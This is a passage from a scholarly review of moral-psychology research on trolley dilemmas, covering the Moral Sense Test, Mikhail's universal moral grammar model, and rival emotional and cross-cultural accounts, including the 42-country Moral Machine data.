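| Denise | a by-product | 89% (87–91) | 89% |
| Frank | a means | 11% (9–13) | 11% |
| Ned | a means | 56% (53–59) | 55% |
| Oscar | a by-product | 72% (69–74) | 72% |

The 2008 chapter by Hauser and colleagues uses the same data, and the one-point difference for Ned doesn't matter. Some numbers in the 2007 article are plainly misprints. One table has 90% of men approving of Frank's shove, which is impossible if 11% of the whole group did. The same table lists 9,183 white participants in a comparison that included only 2,646 people.

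Approval rates for Denise and Frank differ by 78 points, but those for Ned and Oscar differ by only 16. Most of the original contrast therefore seems to come from something other than the distinction between means and by-product, a distinction that has been the programme's main focus. More than half of the judges also approved of Ned's action, which the principle of double effect is supposed to forbid, whereas practically every English speaker rejects "than Joe's". Hauser and colleagues' conclusion that people use the principle "as a group" is fair if it is not read as a claim about each person.

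In the 1990s, Mikhail and the psychologists Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke gave people the same dilemmas on paper questionnaires. Hauser and colleagues call the web results "virtually identical" to the earlier ones, which is some reassurance about collecting moral judgments from anonymous website visitors. According to the 2007 article, Mikhail was also the only researcher before them to compare the principles behind people's verdicts with the principles people state.

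Only 5.8% of the people who saw both Ned and Oscar in one web session judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues think that people noticed how alike the stories were and gave matching answers. They treat the first answer as better evidence because it is free of the pressure to be consistent. Someone working from Rawls's account could argue the reverse, that comparing similar cases is part of judging carefully, and that nearly everyone who did so dropped the distinction. Later results from the same group, discussed below, count against this argument, but the 2007 data don't settle it.

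Training in philosophy may also matter more than the article suggests. Among people with some exposure to moral philosophy, 53% approved of Ned and 78% of Oscar, a gap of 25 points, compared with 13 points among the rest. Hauser and colleagues found no effect of philosophy, but they tested for it among people who had judged both cases in one session, hardly any of whom distinguished the cases. People who read philosophy may learn to care about the difference between means and by-products, or people who already care about it may be more likely to read philosophy. If they learn it from philosophy, the test was partly measuring an express principle.

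### Asking people for their reasons

After giving their verdicts, participants saw two of their stories again and could write up to 150 words to justify their answers. The researchers focused on people who had judged a pair of cases differently. They counted a justification as sufficient if it correctly named any factual difference between the two stories and claimed that this difference was the basis of the judgment. Taken literally, an answer based on Denise being a woman would have met this standard. The researchers chose a broad standard to avoid deciding for other people what is morally relevant.

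A justification counted as insufficient if it named no such difference. Some people wrote that their judgment was a gut feeling. Others wrote that death was "inevitable" in one case without explaining why. Many gave a reason for each verdict that would have reversed the other. They approved of Denise because five lives are worth more than one, and condemned Frank because killing is wrong.

Of the 597 people who approved of Denise and condemned Frank, the researchers set aside 267 who had left the justification blank or had added facts to the story, for example that a man's body can't stop a train. Only 30% of the remaining 330 gave a sufficient justification. The share was 41% among those who had read some moral philosophy and 27% among the others, though these two groups judged Denise and Frank almost the same way.

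The 2008 chapter's figure of 13% for Ned and Oscar is based on very few people. Since so few had distinguished the cases in one session, the researchers wrote, on average 20 weeks later, to people who had seen only one of them and had either condemned Ned or approved of Oscar. Of the 207 who replied, 68 now condemned Ned and approved of Oscar. Two members of the team coded their explanations and set aside any that either of them thought relied on added facts, which left 23. Three of these were sufficient, which gives the 13%. The researchers report a 95% interval of 2% to 34%, which is more useful than the single figure.

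Another problem is that the researchers did not write to anyone who had approved of Ned or condemned Oscar, so they could not tell how many people had changed their minds in five months. Someone who had changed their mind would look like a person who follows the principle of double effect, and would be unable to explain the difference between the two verdicts.

### Which principles people can state

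Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used a better design. They tested three principles:

- Harm caused by acting is worse than equal harm caused by failing to act.
- Harm used as a means is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect.
- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than equal harm that does not.

The researchers wrote six pairs of stories for each principle, and one story could belong to several pairs. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar to slow it down. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would have kept the man from falling. Frank pushes the man with his hands. Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man there, but he doesn't need the man's body to slow the boxcar. Comparing Evan with each of the others isolates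 one principle at a time.

The 332 participants rated all the stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the expected direction. The remaining pair, which concerned contact, differed in the same direction, but not significantly. So people distinguished means from by-products even when they judged dozens of stories in a row. This suggests that people gave matching answers on Ned and Oscar partly because they had to answer yes or no to two obviously similar stories. But most of the differences were small. For means and by-products, they ranged from about a quarter of a point to just over one point, and only one pair exceeded half a point.

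The participants then saw up to five pairs in which their ratings had followed one of the principles, and explained why they had rated the stories differently. Cushman and colleagues coded 526 answers, each of which could fall into several categories. A sufficient answer this time had to name a difference that could account for the ratings, and 95% of the sufficient answers relied on the principle the pair tested.

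| What the person wrote | Acting and failing to act | Means and by-product | Contact and no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference that accounts for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| That they were unsure or couldn't explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| That there was no moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| A principle that doesn't fit their own ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Facts not in the story, or that they had made a mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

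The two coders agreed less well on answers that didn't fit the person's own ratings, so that row deserves less trust than the others.

People could nearly always say that acting had seemed worse to them than failing to act. They were much worse at naming the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a by-product. Many noticed the difference in physical contact but then rejected it as a reason for judging the cases differently. One person wrote of being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Rawls expected people sometimes to reject a principle once they saw that they had been following it, and some of these people did.

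The 32% from 2006 is well above the 13% for Ned and Oscar in 2007, and the two studies counted differently. In 2007 the researchers dropped everyone who had added facts to the story, while in 2006 they kept them in the total. Dropping them from the 2006 figures too would raise the share who could state the distinction between means and by-product to about 45%, assuming that few answers were both sufficient and embellished. Many people can't state this principle, but it would be an exaggeration to call it inaccessible.

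Cushman and colleagues argue that people invented many of the embellishments as excuses when they couldn't find a reason. If people had misread a story or pressed the wrong button, they should have done so about equally often whichever principle a pair tested. But such explanations followed 9% of judged pairs for means and for contact, and 5% for acting and failing to act. The argument is plausible, but another possible explanation is that stories in which a falling man stops a boxcar are harder to believe than stories in which somebody fails to help.

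### From "cannot say" to "follows a rule"

Hauser and colleagues conclude that people follow the principle of double effect unconsciously, as they do the rule about "Joe's", because people's verdicts fit the principle but they can't state it. This is what one would expect from the linguistic analogy.

Linguists believe in rules of grammar because the rules predict which new sentences people will accept. Speakers' inability to state a rule isn't evidence that it exists, because they would be equally unable to state a rule that didn't exist. It shows only that they don't apply the rule consciously. The case for an unconscious moral rule likewise has to rest on people's verdicts. The best evidence here is that in all six of the 2006 pairs on means and by-products, which used quite different stories, the verdicts differed in the predicted direction. This still leaves the mechanism open. Cushman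 and colleagues use "principle" for any single factor that regularly shifts people's verdicts, and explicitly assume nothing about how the mind produces the shift.

Some people who gave no sufficient justification may also have had a reason but failed to express it in a text box. Hauser and colleagues admit in a note that their coding is crude. A person who wrote that Denise saved lives and that Frank was wrong to kill may have meant that Denise's act was not a killing. That is a real difference between the cases, but the coders would have marked the answer insufficient. It might have been fairer to show people a list of principles and ask which one they had used. The researchers reject this because they think people would pick whichever principle sounded good afterwards. That is a real risk, but without such a test they can't distinguish people who had no reason from people who couldn't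 put their reason into words.

The 2006 comparison is the best reply to this objection. The same kind of people, answering in the same text box, explained the difference between acting and failing to act four times out of five, so a general inability to write doesn't account for the trouble people had explaining the difference between means and by-products. That difference may still be harder to put into words, just as a person may recognise a face but be unable to describe it well.

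Order effects are a different threat because they can change the verdicts themselves. Hauser's group avoided them in 2007 by using first answers and in 2006 by varying the order of the stories. Without such controls the effects can be large, and expertise doesn't seem to reduce them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that the order of the cases influenced professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected whether the philosophers went on to endorse the general principles behind the cases. Varying the order gives a fair average across a group, but if a person's verdict on Denise depends on whether they have just read about Frank, a researcher can't simply infer that person's rule from their answer.

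People may also have no unconscious rule of this kind. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, replying to Hauser and colleagues, points out that people's failure to justify a verdict is evidence of an unconscious rule only if the rule looks like a justification. People might instead follow simple, conscious rules, such as that killing is horrible and letting someone die is pretty bad, and decide a case by how closely it resembles a typical killing. Someone who did this would judge Ned and Oscar differently without having any principle about means, and couldn't give one when asked. The experiments don't rule this out. They show that the distinction between means and by-product, or something that usually goes with it, affects many people's verdicts, and that many of those people don't know it.

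Being able to state a principle doesn't show that a person consciously used it to reach a judgment. The people who explained that acting is worse than failing to act may have worked this out from their own answers, which were on the screen in front of them. Cushman and colleagues accept this and say their method is better suited to ruling out conscious reasoning than to establishing it.

### Replications, and the findings against Hauser

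Other researchers have retested the contrast between Denise and Frank many times. The largest direct replication was part of Many Labs 2, a 2018 project in which dozens of laboratories reran published psychology experiments. Of nearly 7,000 people, 71% approved of turning the trolley and 17% approved of pushing the man. The gap was smaller than in the original data but still very large for a psychology experiment, and many of the project's other replications found little or no effect.

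The effect of whether harm is a means or a by-product has held up less well on its own. Because some researchers had failed to find it when nobody touched the victim, Adam Feltz and Joshua May combined 101 studies with about 24,000 participants in 2017. They found an effect overall, but its size depended mainly on whether the agent harmed the victim by personal contact. This fits the small gap between judgments of Ned and Oscar, who only throw a switch. It also makes the principle of double effect, as a rule that applies the same way regardless of other factors, look less like an accurate description of most people's moral competence.

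Replication also matters here because Harvard announced in August 2010 that an internal investigation had found Marc Hauser solely responsible for eight instances of scientific misconduct. He resigned the following year. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity, which polices research funded by the Public Health Service, found that he had fabricated or falsified data or methods in six federally supported studies. He neither admitted nor denied misconduct, and accepted supervision of any federally funded research for three years. The published findings concern his experiments on monkeys, such as tests of whether tamarins can tell one pattern of syllables from another, and not the Moral Sense Test.

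The Office's silence is weak evidence by itself, because the only funding the 2007 article mentions is a Guggenheim award, which is outside the Office's jurisdiction. It is more reassuring that the website recorded the verdicts and that Liane Young and Fiery Cushman coded the 2007 justifications, while Cushman and a colleague coded those of 2006, with Young breaking ties. But in the monkey experiments, some of the misconduct findings concerned Hauser's own coding of the animals' behaviour. Many Labs 2 has since collected its own verdicts on Denise and Frank, so those results no longer depend on trust in his laboratory. Many Labs 2 did not repeat the comparison of Ned with Oscar or ask people to justify their answers.

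## The rules proposed to explain the judgments

The trolley experiments show that many people judge a harm more severely when the agent needs it to reach his goal, but not how people get from the story about Frank to the judgment that he may not push. The story mentions a footbridge, a backpack and five people on a track, but it doesn't mention a crime or that the man is used as a means. Readers must supply these ideas themselves, and they do so quickly and without noticing.

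In *Universal moral grammar*, John Mikhail (2007) proposes that people are intuitive lawyers, who readily think of human acts in legal terms. On his account, two legal rules that people know only tacitly explain their judgments in a very large class of cases: a ban on intentional battery and the principle of double effect. Battery here means touching people, or causing something to touch them, without their consent. Consent includes what people would have agreed to if asked, so a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient need not commit battery.

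### The steps from a story to a verdict

The model in *Elements of Moral Cognition* has six steps.

1. Put the events of the story in order of time.
2. Work out which events cause which, from their timing and from background knowledge.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
4. Assign intentions. Unless the story suggests otherwise, assume that the agent is a person of good will whose goal is the good effect. Whatever he must bring about to reach that goal is a means, and everything else he causes is a side effect.
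5. Find the legal wrongs, such as battery and homicide, and note whether each is an end, a means or a side effect.
6. Apply rules that make the act forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

Mikhail writes an act as "S's V-ing at t(α)", where S is the agent, V is a verb and t(α) is the time. S's V-ing *K-generates* S's U-ing when S knowingly does the one by doing the other. The definition requires that the two acts differ, that the V-ing come earlier and that it result in the U-ing. S's V-ing *I-generates* S's U-ing when, in addition, the U-ing is S's goal or a means to it. In this notation, the rules come out roughly as follows:

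- S's V-ing at t(α) is forbidden if it K-generates S's committing battery or homicide at t(β), unless the principle of double effect justifies it.
- The principle justifies it if S's V-ing does not I-generate the battery or homicide, the good effects are intended and the bad ones are not, the good effects outweigh the bad, and S has no morally better alternative.
- An act is permissible if no rule forbids it, and obligatory if a rule forbids leaving it undone.

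Mikhail adds a Rescue Principle, which forbids people to stand by when they could easily prevent a death without breaking a weightier rule. It is the main source of obligations in the trolley cases. If Denise's side track were empty, the principle would forbid her to let the trolley continue, so she would be obliged to turn it.

### Deriving the four verdicts

Frank touches the man and throws him off the bridge, causing the trolley to hit him and stop before it reaches the five. Frank's goal, by default, is the good effect, saving the five. The touching, the throwing and the collision are all means, because they lie on the causal path to that goal. The man consented to none of them, so Frank commits three intentional batteries. The man's death is a side effect, because the trolley would have stopped even if he had survived. Mikhail's model still forbids the push, because Frank needed to commit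 the batteries to save the five. The principle of double effect cannot justify an act that I-generates a battery, even though five lives outweigh one.

Denise throws the switch and the trolley leaves the main track, which is enough to save the five. Her means, throwing a switch and turning a trolley, are not wrongs. The trolley then hits and kills the person on the side track. She has knowingly committed battery and homicide, which would normally make her act forbidden, but both are side effects. She intends only the good effect, five lives outweigh one, and her only alternative is to let the five die. The principle of double effect therefore permits her to turn the trolley. She isn't obligated to turn it, because the Rescue Principle does not require a rescue that involves killing someone.

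Ned's and Oscar's cases are harder to tell apart because in both the agent throws a switch, the trolley hits a man, and five people escape, in that order. The cases differ only in what slows the trolley. In Ned's case, the collision with the man slows it, so the collision is a means to the goal and Ned commits an intentional battery. In Oscar's case, the trolley hits the man on its way to the heavy object, which slows it. The battery is a side effect, and the other conditions hold as they did for Denise. The model therefore classifies Ned's act as forbidden and Oscar's as permissible.

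### How well the rules fit

Mikhail tested the model on twelve trolley problems. He took the more common answer to each as the considered judgment that the rules had to produce. Besides the cases of Ned and Oscar, the twelve include those of Ian, who pushes a man off a footbridge much as Frank does, and Victor, who throws a switch that drops a man from a footbridge.

| Act | Intentional batteries | The rules' verdict | People who approved |
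|---|---|---|---|
| Ian pushes a man off the bridge | 3 | Forbidden | 10% |
| Victor drops a man off the bridge with a switch | 2 | Forbidden | 37% |
| Ned turns the trolley into a man who slows it | 1 | Forbidden | 48% |
| Oscar turns the trolley into an object with a man in front of it | 0 | Permissible | 62% |

The rules match all four majorities, but they predict a break in approval only between Ned and Oscar. The largest difference in approval is between Ian and Victor, whose cases the rules treat alike. Approval rises steadily as the number of intentional batteries falls, which suggests that something like their number matters to people. A rule that forbids any intentional battery gives the same verdict whether there is one or several.

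Ned's case also shows the risk of treating the majority answer as the considered judgment. Only 52% of Mikhail's participants thought Ned's act was forbidden, while a narrow majority in the web experiment by Hauser's group thought it was permissible. The same rule therefore matches the majority answer in one group but not the other.

The philosopher Mark Phelan, reviewing *Elements of Moral Cognition*, found a further gap in step 4. Suppose that Sam, who has never hit a ball before, hits one through a neighbour's window. He hit the ball, and this resulted in the window breaking afterwards, so by Mikhail's definition he knowingly broke the window, though in fact he didn't. Mikhail avoids the problem by assuming that every agent in his stories knows the effects of what he does. But a theory of people's judgments should also explain whether they *think* the agent knows. Phelan doubts, for instance,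 that anyone thinks of Ian as knowingly committing one battery by touching the man and another by throwing him. If they don't, Ian commits no more batteries than Victor, and the model no longer offers even a partial explanation of why people judge him so much more harshly.

### What a correct description would require

Matching twelve majority answers is a fairly weak test for a model with this many parts. Demont (2013) explains in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* that a descriptively adequate theory must do more. Its principles must yield every moral judgment a person could make, including those about cases nobody has thought of, and assign to each the same structural description that the person's mind constructs.

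Researchers can test that last requirement by asking about the intermediate steps. They could ask people whether Ned meant the trolley to hit the man before asking whether he may throw the switch. According to the model, the people who think he meant it should be the ones who condemn him. If people who didn't think he meant it condemned him just as often, step 4 would not be producing their verdicts, even if the model's final answers matched theirs.

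Ron Mallon, in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, thinks such evidence is still missing. He distinguishes an external theory, whose principles capture people's judgments, from an internal one, which describes the mechanisms that produce them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Shaun Nichols about the principle of double effect, which requires that the good outweigh the bad and that the agent not intend the bad. One mental system might count lives while a different one reacts to intended harm. Together they would produce the judgments that the principle predicts, although no part of the mind contained the principle. Mallon adds that agreement among people, even across cultures, cannot show whether one mental faculty is at work or thousands.

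Hauser, Young and Cushman replied that they are looking for principles in the head, and that finding principles that fit the judgments is the first step. They admitted that they could not yet say whether the principles in their experiments belong to a moral faculty or to other systems that supply it with information. They also welcomed the possibility of several systems, since the language faculty has separate subsystems for sounds, meanings and sentence structure. This reply is reasonable, but if a moral faculty may consist of any number of systems, evidence of several systems no longer counts against it.

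Following the vision scientist David Marr, Mikhail concentrates on the problem the mind has to solve and leaves the mechanism for later. On this approach, it matters more that Nichols's two systems together compute double effect than that they are separate. But Mikhail then needs another reason to call the principle operative, since "operative" was supposed to mean that it produces the judgments.

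Mallon also raises a difficulty about what belongs to moral competence. Some studies find that people in trolley cases prefer to save their relatives. Suppose that evolution has given people a mechanism that treats a death as worse the more closely the victim is related to the person judging. Rawls would probably discard its effects as distortion, since he excluded judgments that serve a person's own interests. A psychologist describing the mechanism would have to include them, because favouring relatives is part of how it works. Hauser and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether such biases belong to competence or performance. Until someone settles this, two theorists could describe the same mind correctly and still disagree about its moral grammar.

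### Muscles and batteries

The psychologist Joshua Greene has defended the main rival account. He thinks that stories like Frank's trigger an alarm-like emotional response, and that without it people mostly weigh harms against benefits. In his early brain-imaging studies, stories about up-close, personal harm produced more activity in brain areas that process emotion.

Mikhail replied to Greene in *Any Animal Whatever* that 22 of the 25 stories describe what a lawyer would recognise at first sight as deliberate battery or murder. He classed two more as rape or sexual battery and the last as a negligent failure to act. So the brain might be responding to crimes. This is a good objection to the design of the studies, but it doesn't show that his explanation is right. If nearly every upsetting story also describes a crime, we cannot tell from the scans whether people condemned the acts because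 they were upset or were upset because they had recognised a crime.

Hauser and colleagues thought that the cases of Ned and Oscar counted against Greene's account, since both men only throw a switch and neither act is more personal than the other. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested to them how an emotional account might still explain the different judgments. If we imagine the man jumping clear of the track, his escape ruins Ned's plan but makes things easier for Oscar. People may therefore feel differently about the two men's plans without applying any principle.

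In 2009 Greene and his colleagues studied what makes a harm feel personal by comparing versions of the footbridge story in which the agent pushes the man with his hands, pushes him with a pole, or opens a trapdoor beneath him from nearby or from a distance. People objected to the pole about as much as to the hands, and distance made little difference. They objected more when the agent's own muscles supplied the force that struck the victim, which the researchers called personal force.

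They then tested whether the effect of personal force depends on whether the harm is a means or a by-product. In one of the by-product stories, the agent has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off on the way. Personal force made people's judgments harsher when the harm was a means, but had practically no effect when the harm was a by-product.

The six steps as Mikhail states them do not predict this, since any intentional battery makes an act forbidden. They would predict it with a small amendment, under which each *additional* intentional battery makes an act worse. Pushing a man off a bridge would then be worse than dropping him, because the push is one more battery. When a runner knocks a man aside by accident or as an unwanted effect, the contact adds nothing because it is not intentional. The amended model would also treat the pole like the hands, because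 in law a person can commit battery with an object. Greene's interaction therefore does not refute the legal approach itself, but it does show that verdicts come in degrees that the published rules leave out. Phelan's doubt about whether people perceive these extra batteries applies to the amendment too.

Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers it well established that double effect describes a consistent feature of people's moral judgments, but its cause is disputed. Most of the psychological theories he reviews treat the pattern as an accidental by-product of how the mind is built, which would mean that people do not hold the principle, even tacitly. If these theories are right, Mikhail's steps would still be a useful summary of the verdicts, but not a description of moral knowledge.

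### Patients with damaged emotions

Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) report in *Our multi-system moral psychology* that proponents of moral grammar have doubted that moral judgment depends on emotion. These proponents point out that people must work out who did what, and with what intention, before they can react emotionally to it. The strong version of Hauser's theory holds that emotion comes only after the judgment, and so predicts that people who lost their emotional responses would still judge normally.

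Michael Koenigs, Hauser, Young, Cushman and others tested this prediction in a 2007 study of six adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps link emotion to decision making. People with this damage respond less than others to disturbing pictures and emotional memories. The researchers gave the six a set of Greene's dilemmas and compared their answers with those of healthy people and of patients with other brain damage.

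The groups answered alike on non-moral problems and on moral problems with no up-close harm. The six patients were more willing than the others to approve of up-close harm for the greater good, such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five. They differed only on difficult stories, those on which the comparison groups disagreed among themselves. The patients also condemned the acts that nearly everyone else condemned.

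Hauser and colleagues took the study to show that people can judge many moral cases without emotion, and that emotion matters in a narrow set. They proposed that emotion shapes the description of the act that the moral faculty receives, and in doing so they abandoned the strong version of their theory.

The patients' normal answers may also support moral grammar less than they seem to. Hauser and colleagues say that the difficult stories are those that no explicit norm settles. In the easy ones, a patient could rely on an express principle, a rule that he learned as a child and can state. The unconscious rules should matter most when no stated rule gives the answer, and those are the stories on which the patients' answers differed from other people's. But six people with similar damage cannot settle much, and a region that links emotion to decisions may do other things as well.

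Jesse Prinz thinks moral judgments are made of emotion, not just influenced by it. In his view, someone who judges that stealing is wrong has a lasting disposition, which he calls a sentiment, to feel angry at thieves and guilty if they steal. He thinks people respond in the trolley cases both to how vividly an act strikes them and to how closely it resembles a typical killing. He suggests that people judge Oscar more harshly than Denise partly because his story introduces the victim in a twenty-word sentence and hers in a ten-word one.

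Hauser and colleagues reply that something has to decide which acts set off the sentiment, and they call it the moral faculty. But Prinz's answer is resemblance to stored examples, which is a different mechanism from a rule. If resemblance decides, condemnation should fade gradually as an act becomes less like a typical murder, whereas a rule would produce a sharp cutoff. The steady rise in approval from Ian to Oscar looks more like fading. It isn't decisive, because the percentages are shares of people, and each person might be following a sharp rule with the cutoff in a different place.

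### Whether the rules resemble a grammar

A model can correctly predict people's moral judgments without being much like a grammar. Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob argued in 2007 that grammatical concepts are of limited use in studying morality. They thought the evidence weighed against three claims: that moral competence is a separate module of the mind, that it has the layered structure of a grammar, and that moral differences between cultures come from something like the settings of a universal grammar.

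Layered structure matters most for Mikhail's model. Syntax builds sentences from phrases inside phrases, and descriptions of action have layers too. Frank saves the five by stopping the trolley, which he does by putting a man in its path, which he does by pushing him. But a description of someone making soup is layered in the same way. Prinz argues against Hauser that people need a combinatorial system to understand any action, moral or not, and that psychopaths, who are strikingly indifferent to morality, can still recognise that one person is hurting another on purpose. On his view, morality adds the attitude that the act is wrong, and nobody has shown that this attitude has a grammar.

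Dwyer and Hauser replied to Dupoux and Jacob in 2008, accusing them of throwing out the baby, the bathwater and the bathtub. Hauser, Young and Cushman answered a similar charge from Prinz at more length, saying they had never claimed that the system for describing acts is specifically moral. They compared it to hearing, which language uses but which is not specific to language. In a study Hauser took part in, newborns less than 48 hours old did not prefer human speech to the calls of rhesus monkeys. Hauser, Young and Cushman held that the principles that turn descriptions of acts into verdicts are specifically moral.

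This answers the charge that the theory treats ordinary perception of action as moral, but it leaves little in the moral rules that resembles a grammar. Rules of syntax build the structure of a sentence. In Mikhail's model, the first four steps build nearly all of the structure, and they would be much the same for a nonmoral action such as making soup. The rules about battery and double effect then apply to that structure, as a court might apply a short statute to the facts of a case.

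Moral rules would resemble grammatical rules more closely if they applied to their own output. Some seem to, since it is wrong to pay somebody to do something wrong, and perhaps also to praise him for accepting the money. To judge such a case, people have to evaluate one act in order to evaluate another, and the chain has no obvious limit. Twelve stories about single agents and trolleys cannot show whether people do this by a general rule.

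Prinz objects more generally that vision and the control of movement share the features that are supposed to link morality to language. They too have an innate basis, combine simple elements and work unconsciously, so one could equally speak of a vision analogy. Hauser and colleagues can accept this. On the weak version of their analogy, it matters little whether morality works like language, as long as the comparison gets people to ask what mature moral competence consists of. Mikhail needs more from the analogy, because he argues from the range of moral judgments to a complex system of rules, and the same argument would also support a complicated system of some other kind.

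### Whether a computation can contain an "ought"

Demont grants Mikhail the whole Chomskian framework but objects to the move from step 3 to step 6. Labeling a death as a bad effect describes what happens without telling anyone what to do. The intuition that Frank *ought not* to push includes a prescription, so if the computations are to constitute the intuition, they have to generate that prescription. In the model, the "ought" comes from legal wrongs such as battery, so Demont asks where the mind gets that concept.

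If the concept is innate, he argues, the claim is unfalsifiable, since a defender could always dismiss contrary data as distorted by performance. If people learn it, the theory no longer explains moral intuitions purely by states inside the person, as Mikhail intends it to. Neither argument is very strong. A nativist could dismiss contrary data this way, but need not. If people who had never encountered a law against battery did not mind unwelcome contact, that would be evidence that the concept is not innate. And a learned concept can still be internal. English speakers learn the word "dog" from other people, but it is part of their internal language.

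Demont also objects that nobody can determine in advance whether an arbitrary computation will finish, while a rational person who understands a case always has a definite intuition about it. But many thoughtful people have no definite intuition about Ned. The result about computations also concerns programs in general. It is easy to prove that some particular programs finish, and these would include one that applies six steps to a short story.

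Demont's objection to the presumption of good will is stronger. Mikhail suggests that people pursue good and avoid evil by something like an innate instinct, and Demont infers that wrongdoers would then have a defect and should be treated rather than punished. This doesn't follow if the presumption is one that judges make about strangers in a story, because they drop it as soon as there is evidence of malice. But the model includes very little about how they drop it, or what they infer when they do.

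Part of Demont's main objection still stands, and it concerns the model's last step. The model predicts when a mind will output "forbidden", but it does not explain what makes that output a moral verdict rather than a prediction of what a court would say. A cynical lawyer could reach such a prediction by the same six steps. Prinz can explain the difference because he holds that a moral verdict is partly a feeling. Mikhail could reply that linguists describe which sentences people accept without first explaining what it is to find a sentence acceptable, and that may be enough for a descriptive theory.

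### Inferring what an agent intends

Later modeling has mostly focused on step 4. Sydney Levine, Mikhail and Alan Leslie tested the presumption of good will in 2018, and reported that people tend to read good intentions into acts with both good and bad effects. But a default is too crude, because nobody would still presume that Denise meant well if she had turned the trolley away from one person and onto five.

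In 2015 Max Kleiman-Weiner, Levine and two colleagues proposed a way to infer intentions from choices. They represent a decision as a diagram of the available acts, what each act would cause, and how much the agent values the results. Assuming that the agent chooses rationally, an observer can work backwards from the choice to the values behind it. An effect counts as intended if it was needed to motivate the choice, meaning that the agent would have acted differently had the effect been bound to happen anyway.

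If the trolley were going to hit the man on the loop whatever Ned did, the collision would slow it, the five would escape, and Ned would have no reason to throw the switch. So he intended the collision. If the trolley were going to hit the man in Oscar's case regardless, the five would still be in danger and Oscar would still throw the switch, so he did not intend the collision. The model thus distinguishes means from by-products without a special rule, and it also gives a sensible result for a version of Denise who prefers to kill five.

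The model also improves on Mikhail's rules by producing graded judgments. It combines the inferred intentions with the number of lives at stake, and the researchers compared its results with people's ratings of both intention and permissibility in familiar and new trolley problems. Asking for both ratings comes close to testing the intermediate steps, a test that a descriptively adequate theory has to pass. But the researchers draw the diagram themselves, so the model starts after step 2 and leaves unexplained how people get from a paragraph about a trolley to a causal structure.

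Other successors doubt that permissibility depends mainly on forbidden acts and intentions. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner, Cushman and others published experiments in 2020 about people who fish in a shared lake and could switch to a more effective hook. It does no harm if a few of them switch, but the fish die out if they all do. Many participants judged a single fisher by what would happen if everyone who wanted the hook felt free to use it, and a formal model of that reasoning predicted their judgments. A single fisher who switches commits no battery and harms nobody, so Mikhail's two rules would permit the switch.

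## Evidence on whether moral competence is shared and innate

Universal moral grammar holds that people everywhere share a moral grammar, at least in outline, and that part of it is innate. A rule that fits the verdicts of American website visitors may describe only Americans, or only website visitors, rather than people in general.

Moral competence could be shared without being innate, although people often offer evidence for one as evidence for the other. Nearly everyone believes that fire burns, for example, because they learned it. If a survey found the same moral verdicts in every country, people might have been born with the principles behind those verdicts, or they might all have learned them in similar ways. Different verdicts would not settle the question either, because the same innate principles could develop into different moralities, just as English and Japanese develop from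 the same innate starting point on Chomsky's theory.

### The same order in 42 countries

Hauser and colleagues searched the data from their Moral Sense Test for any group that did not judge Denise and Frank differently. A dozen people would usually be enough to show a difference as large as the one they had found, so they tested every nationality, religion, age group and level of schooling with more than twelve people. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 nationalities they list. The exception was Ireland, with only 16 people, where the result was close to significant (p = 0.07).

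So the contrast is widespread among people who found an English-language website about moral dilemmas and chose to use it. Users from different countries may have had a lot else in common, and the researchers accept that this is the main limit on their study. The comparison of Ned with Oscar bears more directly on the distinction between means and by-product, but it was tested in fewer groups because the difference was small, and a group needed 420 people for a test as reliable as the first. The researchers found the difference among men, women, Protestants, people with no religion and several age groups, but they report no results by nationality for this comparison.

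The largest survey came from the Moral Machine, a website built to study what people want self-driving cars to do, which also offered three ordinary trolley problems. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people in ten languages, with at least 200 people from each country. Their Switch, Loop and Footbridge stories resemble Denise's, Ned's and Frank's, respectively. In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch, less willing in Loop, and least willing in Footbridge. The averages across countries were 81%, 72% and 51%.

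Smaller studies had found similar results. Awad and colleagues report that in Many Labs 2, people preferred acting in Switch to acting in Loop in 17 of 19 countries, although the difference was significant in only 11. The two countries without this preference had very small samples.

This is good evidence that people in many countries rank these three killings in the same order, but they don't agree on which of them are wrong. Mikhail's rules forbid the act in Loop as well as in Footbridge, yet in the average country nearly three quarters of participants would do it in Loop. The website also had no story like Oscar's, so the gap between Switch and Loop might come from something other than using a man as a means, such as the odd shape of the track.

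The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied much more from country to country, even where samples were big. Awad and colleagues conclude that culture strongly influences answers to Footbridge. They found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with relational mobility data, the correlation between mobility and willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge.

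Their explanation is that people who endorse the sacrifice strike others as less trustworthy, and that being distrusted does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If people in such countries keep quiet about what they think, the difference is in performance. But Awad and colleagues suggest that social pressure might also make some acts unthinkable, which would mean it had changed people's competence. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from survey answers alone.

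The sample was far from representative, since about a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. That may partly explain why half of the participants would push the man, when only 11% of Hauser's visitors had thought it permissible. The website also asked what the man in the story should do, rather than whether the act was permissible. But Awad and colleagues cite other data showing that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen steadily over recent decades, to about 45% to 60% among people born after 1990. Genes don't change that fast, so something people learn must affect these verdicts.

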